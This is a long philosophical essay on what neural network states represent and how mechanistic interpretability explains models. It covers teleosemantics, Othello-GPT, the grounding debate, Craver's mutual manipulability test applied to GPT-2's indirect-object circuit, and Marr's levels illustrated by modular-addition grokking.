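Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan did much to develop in the 1980s, hold that what a state represents depends on its function, and that its function depends on its history. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but their function is to pump blood because that kept animals with hearts alive. Similarly, a state that persisted because it helped an animal deal with dogs represents dogs, so it is an error when a fox triggers the state, no matter how often that happens.

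A state's history doesn't always determine a single content for it. Frogs and toads snap at small, dark, moving things, and this helped their ancestors because most of those things were flies. According to Karen Neander, the toad's state represents small, dark, moving objects because its function is to respond to them. Nicholas Shea describes the frog's task as catching flies, or nutritious things, because the darkness and smallness of what frogs caught did not help the habit persist. If a frog swallows a small, dark, moving pellet, it has failed at its task on Shea's account, but on Neander's the state that triggered the strike was accurate.

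Shea's account is the easiest of these to apply to a network, because it doesn't require evolution. It defines a system's tasks by the outcomes that stabilised its behaviour, as Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* The stabilising process can be natural selection, the system's own survival, or learning from feedback. A state's content is then whatever it has to match for the system to succeed at those tasks.

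Training is a kind of learning from feedback, since it adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a measure of how badly the network performs. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that training differs from evolution because mutations are random, while training changes the weights in a direction meant to lower the loss. They reply that both processes establish a goal, and with it a difference between normal and abnormal functioning. This is a good reply, because a trait's function depends on why it persisted, not on how it first arose. A more serious difference is in what the feedback measures, since a frog that keeps missing flies goes hungry, while the first stage of a language model's training scores it only on text.

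### Matching the structure of the world

Robert Cummins, and later Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, held that a representation's content depends on its resemblance to what it represents. A map resembles a city because distances on the map are proportional to distances on the ground. A set of internal states resembles a domain in this sense if some mapping *f* pairs states with things in the domain so that a relation *R* holds between states *a* and *b* exactly when a relation *S* holds between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*). *R* and *S* can be different kinds of relation. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places strongly excite one another, and some models of route planning use these connections to find the shortest path.

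Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that BERT and two similar language models tend to produce similar activations for the names of colours that look alike to people. Anders Søgaard has used findings of this kind to argue that a model can represent the world without perceiving it.

Williams warns that correspondences are too easy to find. For example, distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Patel and Pavlick's colour-naming experiment illustrates a subtler problem, because the model's knowledge of how colours relate to one another fitted the false, rotated pairings as well as the true ones.

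Williams holds that a correspondence fixes content only if the system exploits it, meaning that later processing responds to the internal relation and the system succeeds because that relation matches what it represents. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found some evidence that later processing does respond in this way. Their models added a particular vector to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and adding the same vector to "China" pushed the answer towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Even where it worked, it did not show whether the vector matches the relation between countries and their capitals or a pattern in how people write about them.

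The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the same gap. They measured how similarly each model represents every pair of inputs and compared these patterns across models. Larger and more capable models agreed more, even when one processed images and the other text. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models are converging because they are approximating the same underlying reality.

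*The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that agreement between models doesn't determine what their states are about. Agreement between image and text models makes it less likely that their shared structure is a quirk of written language, but that structure may still be a statistical pattern common to photographs and text, without any state having the function of tracking what they depict or describe. The measurements are also in doubt, because Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that larger models are more likely to agree by chance. When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared. The more modest, local agreement that remained suggests that models learn some similar useful structures, but it is weak evidence that they represent a single reality.

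### Which stage of training counts

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, that few people hear about it, and that nobody retrains the model. "Warsaw" is now the wrong answer when someone asks for Poland's capital, but still the most likely next word. Whether the model makes a mistake by outputting "Warsaw" depends on whether its task is to answer the question or to predict the text.

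Williams proposes to settle this by looking at what drove the training. In pre-training, a model predicts the next token in existing text, and its weights change according to how far the prediction was from the actual next token. True statements are often likely, but pre-training favours a falsehood when it is more likely. Many models then undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate answers for qualities such as honesty, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. At this stage, an answer can score lower because it is false. On this view, "Warsaw" would still be a success for a model with only pre-training, but a failure for a chatbot whose raters rewarded true answers.

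In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reach a similar conclusion. They distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting tokens, from further functions it fulfils by doing so, and argue that human feedback adds the function of being accurate.

The weak point of this argument is that raters may share a false belief, in which case training will reward the false answer. Approved answers, much like likely text in pre-training, are then usually true, but training doesn't reward them for being true. Cojocariu (2026) makes a related objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, that a language model borrows its connection to the world from its raters and has none of its own. Defenders can reply that when raters check an answer against the facts, their approval depends on the facts. This reply doesn't cover answers that raters judge from memory or by how plausible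 they sound.

The problem is smaller where success depends on a physical outcome. In 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière looked back on their paper and gave robot-control models such as Google's Gemini Robotics as an example. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because those states help select actions that change the world in the intended way.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can be enough. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network that infers the situation and predicts the text from it needs fewer parameters than one that memorises sequences. A state could then have the function of tracking the world even though the whole model's task is to predict text, just as an eye has the function of seeing although evolution selects for survival and reproduction. Williams accepts that this is possible.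 But the efficiency argument shows only that a network benefits from tracking something more compact than the text itself, which could be a summary of how words go together.

If several stages of training can fix what a state represents, a single model may contain states whose content was fixed at different stages. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a state which helps to produce true answers persists through fine-tuning because of the information it carries, so it can acquire a new function without changing. In areas where fine-tuning did not reward accuracy, states would keep the function they had from pre-training.

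This has a strange consequence, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained chatbot. It would give the same answers, but its states would represent nothing, because no learning process had selected them. If a model with only pre-training reached those weights by luck, its states would have only the contents that pre-training can provide. An auditor who had a model's weights but not its training history could therefore learn everything about how it works and still not know what some of its states represent.

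It is less clear whether learning within a prompt can determine what a representation is about. Given a few examples in a prompt, a model can pick up a new task without any change to its weights. Von Oswald and colleagues found that in some transformers this involves something like a small training process, run while the model reads. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such a process can give activations a temporary function, and that the function can concern the world if the examples do. They cite the colour-naming task, where the right answer depends on what colours are like. But the rotated version counts against them, because the model did just as well there with answers that were wrong about colours and right only by the standard of the prompt. At most, a prompt can make an internal state represent the world if the prompt's examples happen to be true. It is also unclear how far large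 models learn from ordinary prompts in the way von Oswald and colleagues describe.

### What Othello-GPT represents

Othello-GPT is the best test case for these theories because researchers know exactly what its training text describes. A linear probe could recover the board state from the model's activations when the pieces were labeled "mine" and "yours", but not when they were labeled "black" and "white".

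Simple algebra shows why the labels could matter so much. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then *c* = *m* × *t*, where 1 is black and −1 is white.

| Disc | Player to move | *m* | *t* | *c* = *m* × *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 |
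| Black | White | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the network stores *m* and *t* along separate directions. A linear probe can compute only a weighted sum, *am* + *bt* + *k*, and classify the disc as black if the result is positive. For the two black cases, *a* + *b* + *k* and −*a* − *b* + *k* must both be positive, and adding them shows that *k* must be positive. For the two white cases, −*a* + *b* + *k* and *a* − *b* + *k* must both be negative, so *k* must be negative. No choice of *a*, *b* and *k* meets both requirements. A non-linear probe can classify all four cases correctly because it can multiply *m* by *t*.

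A legal move in Othello traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. This rule is the same for both colours, so a network that stores each disc as the current player's or the opponent's can use one set of calculations for both players.

Li and colleagues had used the categories of someone watching the game. Their non-linear probes still had an error rate of only 1.7%, because such probes can convert the network's categories into the researcher's. Success with a flexible probe is therefore poor evidence that a network uses the same categories as the researcher. "Mine" and "yours" fit better, but they are still human terms. The network predicts both players' moves rather than playing for one side, so "discs of whoever moves next" would be a more neutral description.

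The activations carry information about both colour and ownership, so an informational theory gives no reason to prefer either as what they represent. On a teleosemantic theory, ownership is the better candidate, because it is what helped the network find legal moves and so reduced its loss.

The list of moves completely determines the position, so a state that tracks the position also tracks a complicated property of the list, and could be about that property instead of the board. Li and colleagues' interventions are evidence that the states are about the board. When they edited the activations to encode positions that no legal sequence of moves can produce, the network still predicted moves that would be legal in those positions. The encoded position explains these predictions, whereas a property of the actual list would not.

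Coelho Mollo and Millière treat board games as the best case for the claim that pre-training can give representations their content, but they acknowledge that ordinary text has few rules as strict as Othello's. They now also take seriously the possibility that what large models represent matches no human concepts. The Othello result makes this more plausible, since researchers had to change their labels even for a game whose rules they knew completely.

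### Whether text is enough

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages, and starts answering in place of one islander. It can reply to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the word with the thing.

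Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the connection can be indirect, through other people. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have learned about it from others. Models learn from text written by people who have dealt with the world, so they can be connected to things in the same way. Williams is less sure that the text preserves the necessary information, because people constantly write about things that are absent, past or fictional.

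Cojocariu objects that people who learn from others already have contact with the world. A child who learns the word "cat" has usually met cats, and attaches the word to something familiar. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a language model's complete dependence on others is a substantial difference, but maintain that it affects only how the model's states acquire content, not whether they have any. The uranium example supports them only in part, because it shows that a thinker can refer to one thing indirectly, but not that a system can refer to everything that way.

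Cojocariu also holds that grounding consists in an organism's lived encounters with the world, and that no test conducted in language could detect it. On this view, language models lack grounding by definition, and researchers have nothing to look for inside them.

Adding a camera wouldn't automatically solve the problem either. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that linking the word "dog" to an internal image of a dog only connects one internal state to another. The image still needs something to make it about dogs.

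Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from different theories and argue that language models meet them all. A representation must carry information, affect behaviour, take part in reasoning that resembles ordinary human reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and result from a selection process. Othello-GPT is their main evidence for the first two. For reasoning, they cite a study in which GPT-4 judged whether an object counted as, say, a mop. Like people's judgments, its judgments depended more on the object's shape and use than on why someone had made it. For structure, they cite the work on colours, and for selection, the training process.

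The main weakness of this argument is that its evidence comes from different networks. Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games, and the GPT-4 study measured only answers, not internal states. The evidence supports the claim that networks can meet each condition, but it does not show that any one state in a large language model meets all five.

Goldstein and Levinstein also reply to the claim that a system trained to predict words is only a "stochastic parrot", which repeats patterns without understanding them. Representing physics, for example, would help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook. A capable model might also form hypotheses about what produced its text, just as scientists infer that things too small to see exist. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that there is little direct evidence that models do this. They also have no firm view on what the octopus represents,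 which is reasonable, since Bender and Koller describe only its messages and the theories depend on what happens inside it.

### Evidence that would separate the theories

Williams proposes an experiment for cases where facts about the world differ from patterns in text. For example, writers probably mention Sydney alongside Australia more often than Canberra, the capital. A researcher could adjust a model's activations to match either the real country-capital pairs or the pairs that most often occur together, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Performance means how well the model predicts text if it has only been pre-trained, or how often its answers are true if human feedback has trained it to be accurate. If moving the activations towards the real capitals made a pre-trained model better at predicting text, this would be strong evidence that it uses a representation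 of geography to do so.

Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of this experiment on two models that had only been pre-trained. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude, then moved each city's activations towards or away from its true coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped only slightly. As Williams notes, they measured whether the answers were true, which was not what pre-training had optimized these models for, and they didn't try the rival adjustment towards patterns in the text. Their result shows that the models use something that matches geography, but not that it is useful because it matches.

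A similar experiment could test whether a model's internal states track truth or the approval of raters. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of the model on ratings from people who share a false belief, and another on ratings that depend on checking the facts. If the same internal states tracked the false belief in one copy and the facts in the other, this would support Cojocariu's view that the connection to the world belongs to the raters.

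Experiments on activations cannot show whether a network's history matters to what its states represent, because two networks with the same weights respond identically to every intervention. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest judging theories of content for networks by how well they serve the purposes that make representation a useful concept. A good theory should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify which internal states carry content, and help predict the effects of interventions. Once a researcher has the weights, the network's history adds nothing to those predictions, but it is useful for deciding which of the network's responses are errors.

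## Explaining a network by its mechanisms

Knowing what a network's internal states represent doesn't explain how the network gets from an input to an answer. Biologists face the same problem with cells and brain areas, and usually solve it by describing a mechanism. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one neuron signals to another, the entities include the two cells, the neurotransmitter molecules and the receptors. The first cell releases the molecules, which drift across the gap between the cells and bind to the receptors, changing the second cell's electrical state.

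On this account, a part's function is the role its activity plays in the mechanism. A complete description of a mechanism that runs from A to B to C also has to specify what happens between A and B and between B and C.

Machamer and colleagues wrote only about neurobiology and molecular biology and left open whether their account applies elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers in this tradition mostly describe how scientists use the concept of a mechanism rather than give necessary and sufficient conditions for being one. The practical question for neural networks is therefore whether biologists' methods for finding mechanisms also work on them.

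### Taking a network apart and rebuilding it

In 1993, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two methods for explaining a system by its mechanisms. Decomposition breaks the system's behaviour into simpler operations, and localisation assigns each operation to a part of the system. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies both to neural networks. For Rabiza, a mechanistic explanation of a network identifies the components that matter to its behaviour, the role of each, and how they produce the output together. An optional third step, recomposition, rebuilds the behaviour from the proposed parts.

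Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe how Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues took all three steps with InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team found neurons that respond to curves and traced their connections back to the input. Simple edge filters fed into line detectors, which fed into curve detectors. To test whether the neurons were responding to particular curved objects instead, the team showed the network artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the responses stayed the same.

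They then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same plan, and its curve detectors responded much like the originals. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, since a wrong account would probably have failed it. The result shows that the proposed steps are enough to detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 itself uses those steps comes from tracing its connections, so the case for the account depends on both results.

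### Deciding what counts as a part

Most of a worm's body plays no role when the worm backs away from a touch on the head. In 2007, Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for identifying which parts of a system contribute to a behavior. A part of a system is a component of the mechanism if some change to the part's activity changes what the whole system does, and some change to what the whole system does changes the part's activity. Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary, so the test doesn't settle whether a part is a component if the effect runs in only one direction.

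Three experiments can provide evidence about whether a touch-sensitive neuron in the worm helps make it reverse when touched. Researchers can disable the neuron and see whether the worm still reverses when touched, stimulate the neuron and see whether the worm reverses without a touch, or touch the worm and record whether the neuron fires.

Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini objected that the last part of the test is incoherent. On the standard account of causal experiments, changing one thing shows that it affects another only if the change doesn't also alter the other directly. But the neuron's firing is part of the worm's reversing, so nobody can change the reversing first and then see what happens to all the firing that makes it up.

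In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) reply that nobody intervenes on the whole in this way. The experimenter touches the worm's head, which is the input, and then records the neuron's activity and the worm's movement. Together, the three experiments test whether the neuron's activity lies causally between the input and the output.

They add a matching condition. The activity that researchers produce or prevent in one experiment must be of the same kind as the activity they detect in another, and in an overlapping range. For example, extreme stimulation can kill the worm's neuron, but brushing the worm's head with a hair cannot, so researchers learn nothing from the neuron's death about how the worm responds to touch.

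Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the revised test keeps the spirit of the original while removing its confusion. This dispute matters little for work on networks, where researchers already describe their experiments in terms of inputs, activations and outputs. The matching condition matters more, because it explains why fixing Claude's Golden Gate Bridge direction far above its normal range gave only weak evidence about the direction's ordinary role.

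### Why safety might require mechanisms

Kästner and Crook argue that some safety requirements demand an account of a network's functional organisation, meaning the organised activities of the components that matter to its behaviour. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to understand what those systems can and cannot do. Testing helps, but nobody can test every possible input. Many existing methods explain one decision at a time, for example by highlighting the part of an image that influenced it, and give little indication of what the system will do with a very different image. Kästner and Crook define mechanistic interpretability as the use of coordinated discovery strategies from the life sciences to find a network's functional organisation.

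Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would show that it mattered but not why. The researchers also found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images and to written words, which explains the mistake and predicts similar ones with other labels. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a system with the same weakness scanning for weapons at an airport.

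The example supports part of Kästner and Crook's conclusion. One fact about one type of neuron was enough to predict a class of failures, without an account of how CLIP works overall. They accept that fairly abstract descriptions may be enough for some purposes, and that a fuller account may be worth the effort only when the stakes are high.

### A definition of mechanistic interpretability

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a stricter definition, under which explanations count as mechanistic interpretability only if they are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

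A **model-level** explanation explains the network that assigns probabilities to the next token, not the larger system that samples from those probabilities, calls tools or combines several models. Explaining a chatbot's behaviour by reading its written reasoning is therefore system-level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that this limits the field, because systems act in the world and a group of interacting agents may behave in ways that analysing a single model cannot explain.

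An **ontic** explanation refers to things that exist, not convenient fictions. "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it" gives a sequence of causes, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist.

A **causal-mechanistic** explanation gives the steps from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but leaves out the steps from tungsten to weight. This requirement also rules out explanations that only cite a correlation, a general law (metals expand when heated) or a purpose (the heart exists to pump blood).

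A **falsifiable** explanation is one that an experiment could show to be wrong.

Excluding purposes is compatible with Rabiza's description of networks as mechanisms defined partly by what they are for, if the purpose determines which behaviour needs explaining and the causal steps then explain it. Craver and colleagues similarly hold that there are mechanisms for particular things a worm does, but no mechanism of the worm as such.

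Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful to a model. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation predict the model's outputs. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness over a set of inputs to the extent that the activations it predicts at every layer *i*, *s*<sub>i</sub>, are close to the model's actual activations, *x*<sub>i</sub>. Suppose one pupil works out 18 × 5 by adding 50 and 40, and another by halving 180. Both get 90, so a description of the first pupil's method predicts the second pupil's answer but gets the steps wrong.

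Explanatory faithfulness cannot be the only goal, because a complete record of a network's calculations would match every layer perfectly and explain almost nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this and also want explanations to be concise and understandable to people. They conjecture that such explanations exist for most of what matters in a network's behaviour, but give no argument for this.

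### How GPT-2 small picks a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is one of the most detailed attempts to find a mechanism in a language model. It examines how OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and the main alternative is the subject, "John".

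Wang and colleagues compared the model's scores for the two names by subtracting the subject's score from the indirect object's. The average difference over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, which corresponds to giving "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model and task, probably because the right name there had to score higher than every other word, not just the other name. The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe explains how the model chooses between the two names, but not why it outputs a name at all.

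A simple procedure would solve the task: find all the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small (12 in each of 12 layers) carry out this procedure. A head attends to the current token and those before it, meaning that it gives each a weight, and brings in information from the tokens with the most weight.

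To find the relevant heads, they used a version of activation patching called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with its output for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They made this replacement only along the direct route from the head to a chosen target, which separates the head's direct effect on the target from its effects through other heads. They began with the heads that directly affect the answer, then looked for the heads that affect those, and continued back towards the input.

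| Type of head | Proposed role | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token | Patching their route to the induction heads changes the preference |
| Duplicate-token | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before | On random text, they attend to earlier copies of the current token |
| Induction | Detect the same repetition by using the previous-token heads | On repeated random text, they find and copy what came next last time |
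| S-inhibition | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" | Patching all four turns the name movers' attention back towards "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output | The name they attend to is among their top five outputs over 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to | Patching them strengthens the preference for "Mary" |
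| Backup name mover | Copy names if the name movers stop working | Removing all three name movers weakens the preference by only 5% |

The duplicate-token and induction heads could be passing on the repeated name or its location in the sentence. To find out which, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences. Changing the location information weakened the preference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping its location had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore mainly pass on the name's location.

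Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole by replacing everything outside it with average activations, except the feed-forward layers, which they left untouched throughout. The circuit kept 87% of the preference. However, a simpler circuit with no backup or negative name movers came even closer to the full model's performance, even though it left out heads that the model uses. A close match in output is therefore poor evidence that a list of parts is complete.

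A better test of completeness is to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, and check that the two still perform similarly. The circuit passed when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole type at a time. It failed when they searched for the most damaging sets, which produced gaps between the circuit and the model as large as 87% of the original preference.

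Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a successful prediction. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should make it choose "John" more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do with the altered sentences.

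### Applying Craver's test

The S-inhibition heads do well on Craver's test. When the model reads an ordinary sentence, they attend mostly to the second "John". When researchers change the output of these heads, the name movers attend more to "John" and the model's preference for "Mary" weakens. The replacement activations come from similar sentences, so they are within the range these heads normally produce, as the matching condition requires.

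The name movers are a harder case. An ordinary sentence engages them, and patching their direct route to the output greatly weakens the preference, but removing all three has little effect because the backup heads compensate. A researcher who ran only the removal experiment might conclude that the name movers were irrelevant. Craver's test avoids this mistake because failing one of its experiments doesn't disqualify a part.

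The test excludes some of the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues include in the circuit. In the intact model, four of the eight closely resemble name movers and may well contribute. Another seems to copy the subject of the clause, which is the wrong name. If it copies "Mary" only after the name movers are removed, then its activity in the damaged model differs from its ordinary activity, and it would be part of the mechanism by which the damaged model picks a name but not part of the intact model's mechanism.

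Craver's test can also be applied to larger models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Circuit tracing had found steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the substituted activity was about as strong as a real question about California would produce, the Texas features pass Craver's test, because the question activates them and changing them changes the answer.

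This result covers a single prompt, and the method takes as given which tokens each attention head attends to. If applied to GPT-2 small, the method would therefore miss how the S-inhibition heads redirect attention, which is the most informative part of the explanation. Circuit tracing can handle much larger models partly because it leaves such steps unexplained.

### Relevance, role and organisation

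Hu and colleagues propose five principles for deciding how much a finding establishes about a mechanism. Three have already come up in some form: treating the choice of parts as a hypothesis, checking that the network uses the information it carries, and looking for what stays the same across models and conditions. The other two distinguish claims that researchers often treat as one. Evidence that a part is causally relevant doesn't establish what role it plays, and knowing each part's role isn't enough to know how the roles depend on one another.

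Their example of the second distinction is the anterior lateral motor cortex, an area on each side of a mouse's brain that helps to plan movements. In the experiments, a mouse has to wait before responding, and neural activity on both sides predicts its choice. *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior* reports that silencing one side during the delay biases the mouse towards choosing that side. This shows that the area is relevant. The activity also has a plausible role in maintaining the plan during the delay. But each side might maintain the plan by itself, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other.

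Li and colleagues (2016) compared two interventions. When they briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to the pattern it would otherwise have had. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Hu and colleagues needed both results to conclude that either side can maintain the plan and that the connection between them allows one to restore the other.

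In GPT-2 small, removing heads shows which ones are relevant, the experiment on names and locations helps identify a role, and path patching shows which heads depend on which. The failed completeness test concerns how the heads are organised. The damaging sets contained heads of several types, which suggests that the types interact in ways the proposed circuit leaves out.

Hu and colleagues also warn that every such conclusion depends on the method of measurement. Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on its average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences with the same grammatical structure. This kept the information that a name belongs at the end of the sentence and removed only the information about which name.

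### What the concept of a mechanism adds

Craver and colleagues now treat being part of a mechanism as a kind of causal mediation, in which the input affects the output through the part. Wang and colleagues describe path patching as a generalisation of causal mediation analysis, a method for measuring such effects. Philosophers of neuroscience and interpretability researchers have therefore arrived at closely related tests, which is good evidence that explaining a network is the same kind of work as explaining a brain area. But the similarity also raises the question of whether "mechanism" is just another name for the result of a causal analysis.

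Calling the result of these causal experiments a mechanism sets a standard for when the explanation is complete, but it doesn't make the evidence any stronger. A causal graph can be correct if it shows only that the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers, but an account of the mechanism must also explain what that effect is, and do the same for every other step.

By this standard, the explanation of GPT-2 small is unfinished, because Wang and colleagues don't know what the feed-forward layers after the first contribute. Removing any one of these layers did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task.

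Rabiza considers the more basic objection that a network is a mathematical object and so has no physical parts to describe. Rabiza replies that a description of its functional parts is a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately omits details of the hardware. This seems reasonable, since the hardware rarely affects which name a model outputs. The sketch will leave out the hardware's effect in cases where it does matter, as when a program behaves differently on different chips.

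### Whether a diffuse network has parts

The feed-forward layers also illustrate a more serious difficulty. If almost any one of them is dispensable but the whole group is essential, their contribution may be spread too widely to localise. The philosopher Kathleen Creel similarly doubts that a map of a network's components would be enlightening when the components are as small, simple and numerous as artificial neurons.

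Kästner and Crook reply that a part can be a circuit or a pattern spread over many neurons, not just a neuron or a layer. Networks can divide into such parts more or less well, and only experiments can show how well a given network does. Rabiza cites Bricken and colleagues (2023), who used a sparse autoencoder to re-describe a layer of 512 neurons as more than 4,000 features. A human rater who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. But an easily interpreted feature must still pass a test like Craver's to count as part of a mechanism.

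Diffuse organisation also makes brains hard to explain by their mechanisms. Hu and colleagues describe recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode information about a task after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for that information. Diffuse organisation is therefore no reason to think that mechanistic explanation suits brains but not networks, though it may limit such explanations of both. There might also be several equally good ways to divide a network into parts.

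The most stable parts of a mechanism may be the roles its components play, rather than particular heads or neurons. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that some circuits carry out much the same procedure throughout training and in models of different sizes, even though the heads involved differ. If so, an explanation in terms of roles can apply to many models, while one that names specific heads applies only to one model at one point in training. David Marr's distinction between an algorithm and its implementation allows for both kinds of explanation.

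## Explaining a network at several levels

In 1982 David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which researchers can explain a system that processes information. At the computational level, they explain what the system computes and why. At the algorithmic level, they describe how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. At the implementation level, they describe the physical parts that carry out those steps.

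One of Marr's examples was a cash register. It computes a sum because addition fits the rules of shopping. The total can't depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the items, and a free item has to leave it unchanged, which rules out multiplying the prices. The algorithm might add decimal digits from right to left and carry the ones. Either gears or transistors could implement it.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, argue that no level replaces another. The environment determines what a mechanism needs to compute, which it may fail to do. The algorithmic level covers how the mechanism encodes information about that environment and how its parts are organised to produce the result. The physical details limit which functions and algorithms are possible. For example, a diagram of a cash register's gears wouldn't show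 why a free item must leave the total unchanged, and knowing that the register adds wouldn't explain what happens when a gear sticks.

### Adding on a clock face

The best-understood example in a neural network is modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, called the modulus. With a modulus of 5, 3 + 4 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add with a modulus of 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

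What the network computes is clear, because the researchers chose the task. To find the algorithm, they had to study the weights and activations. The network turns each number *a* into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* is 2π*k*/*n*, where *n* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number, the frequency, that sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. The attention and feed-forward steps then combine the two points, using standard identities:

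cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

This adds the angles. The last step gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *n*.

With a modulus of 5 and a frequency of 1, the numbers are 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The angles add up to 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, the position of 2.

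| Candidate answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1: cos(2π(7 − *c*)/5) | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2: cos(4π(7 − *c*)/5) | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each frequency alone gives 2 the highest score, but the wrong answers that score fairly well on one frequency score badly on the other, so the sum separates 2 from them much better. This matters more with a modulus of 113, where a single cosine gives the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies. Removing those five reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

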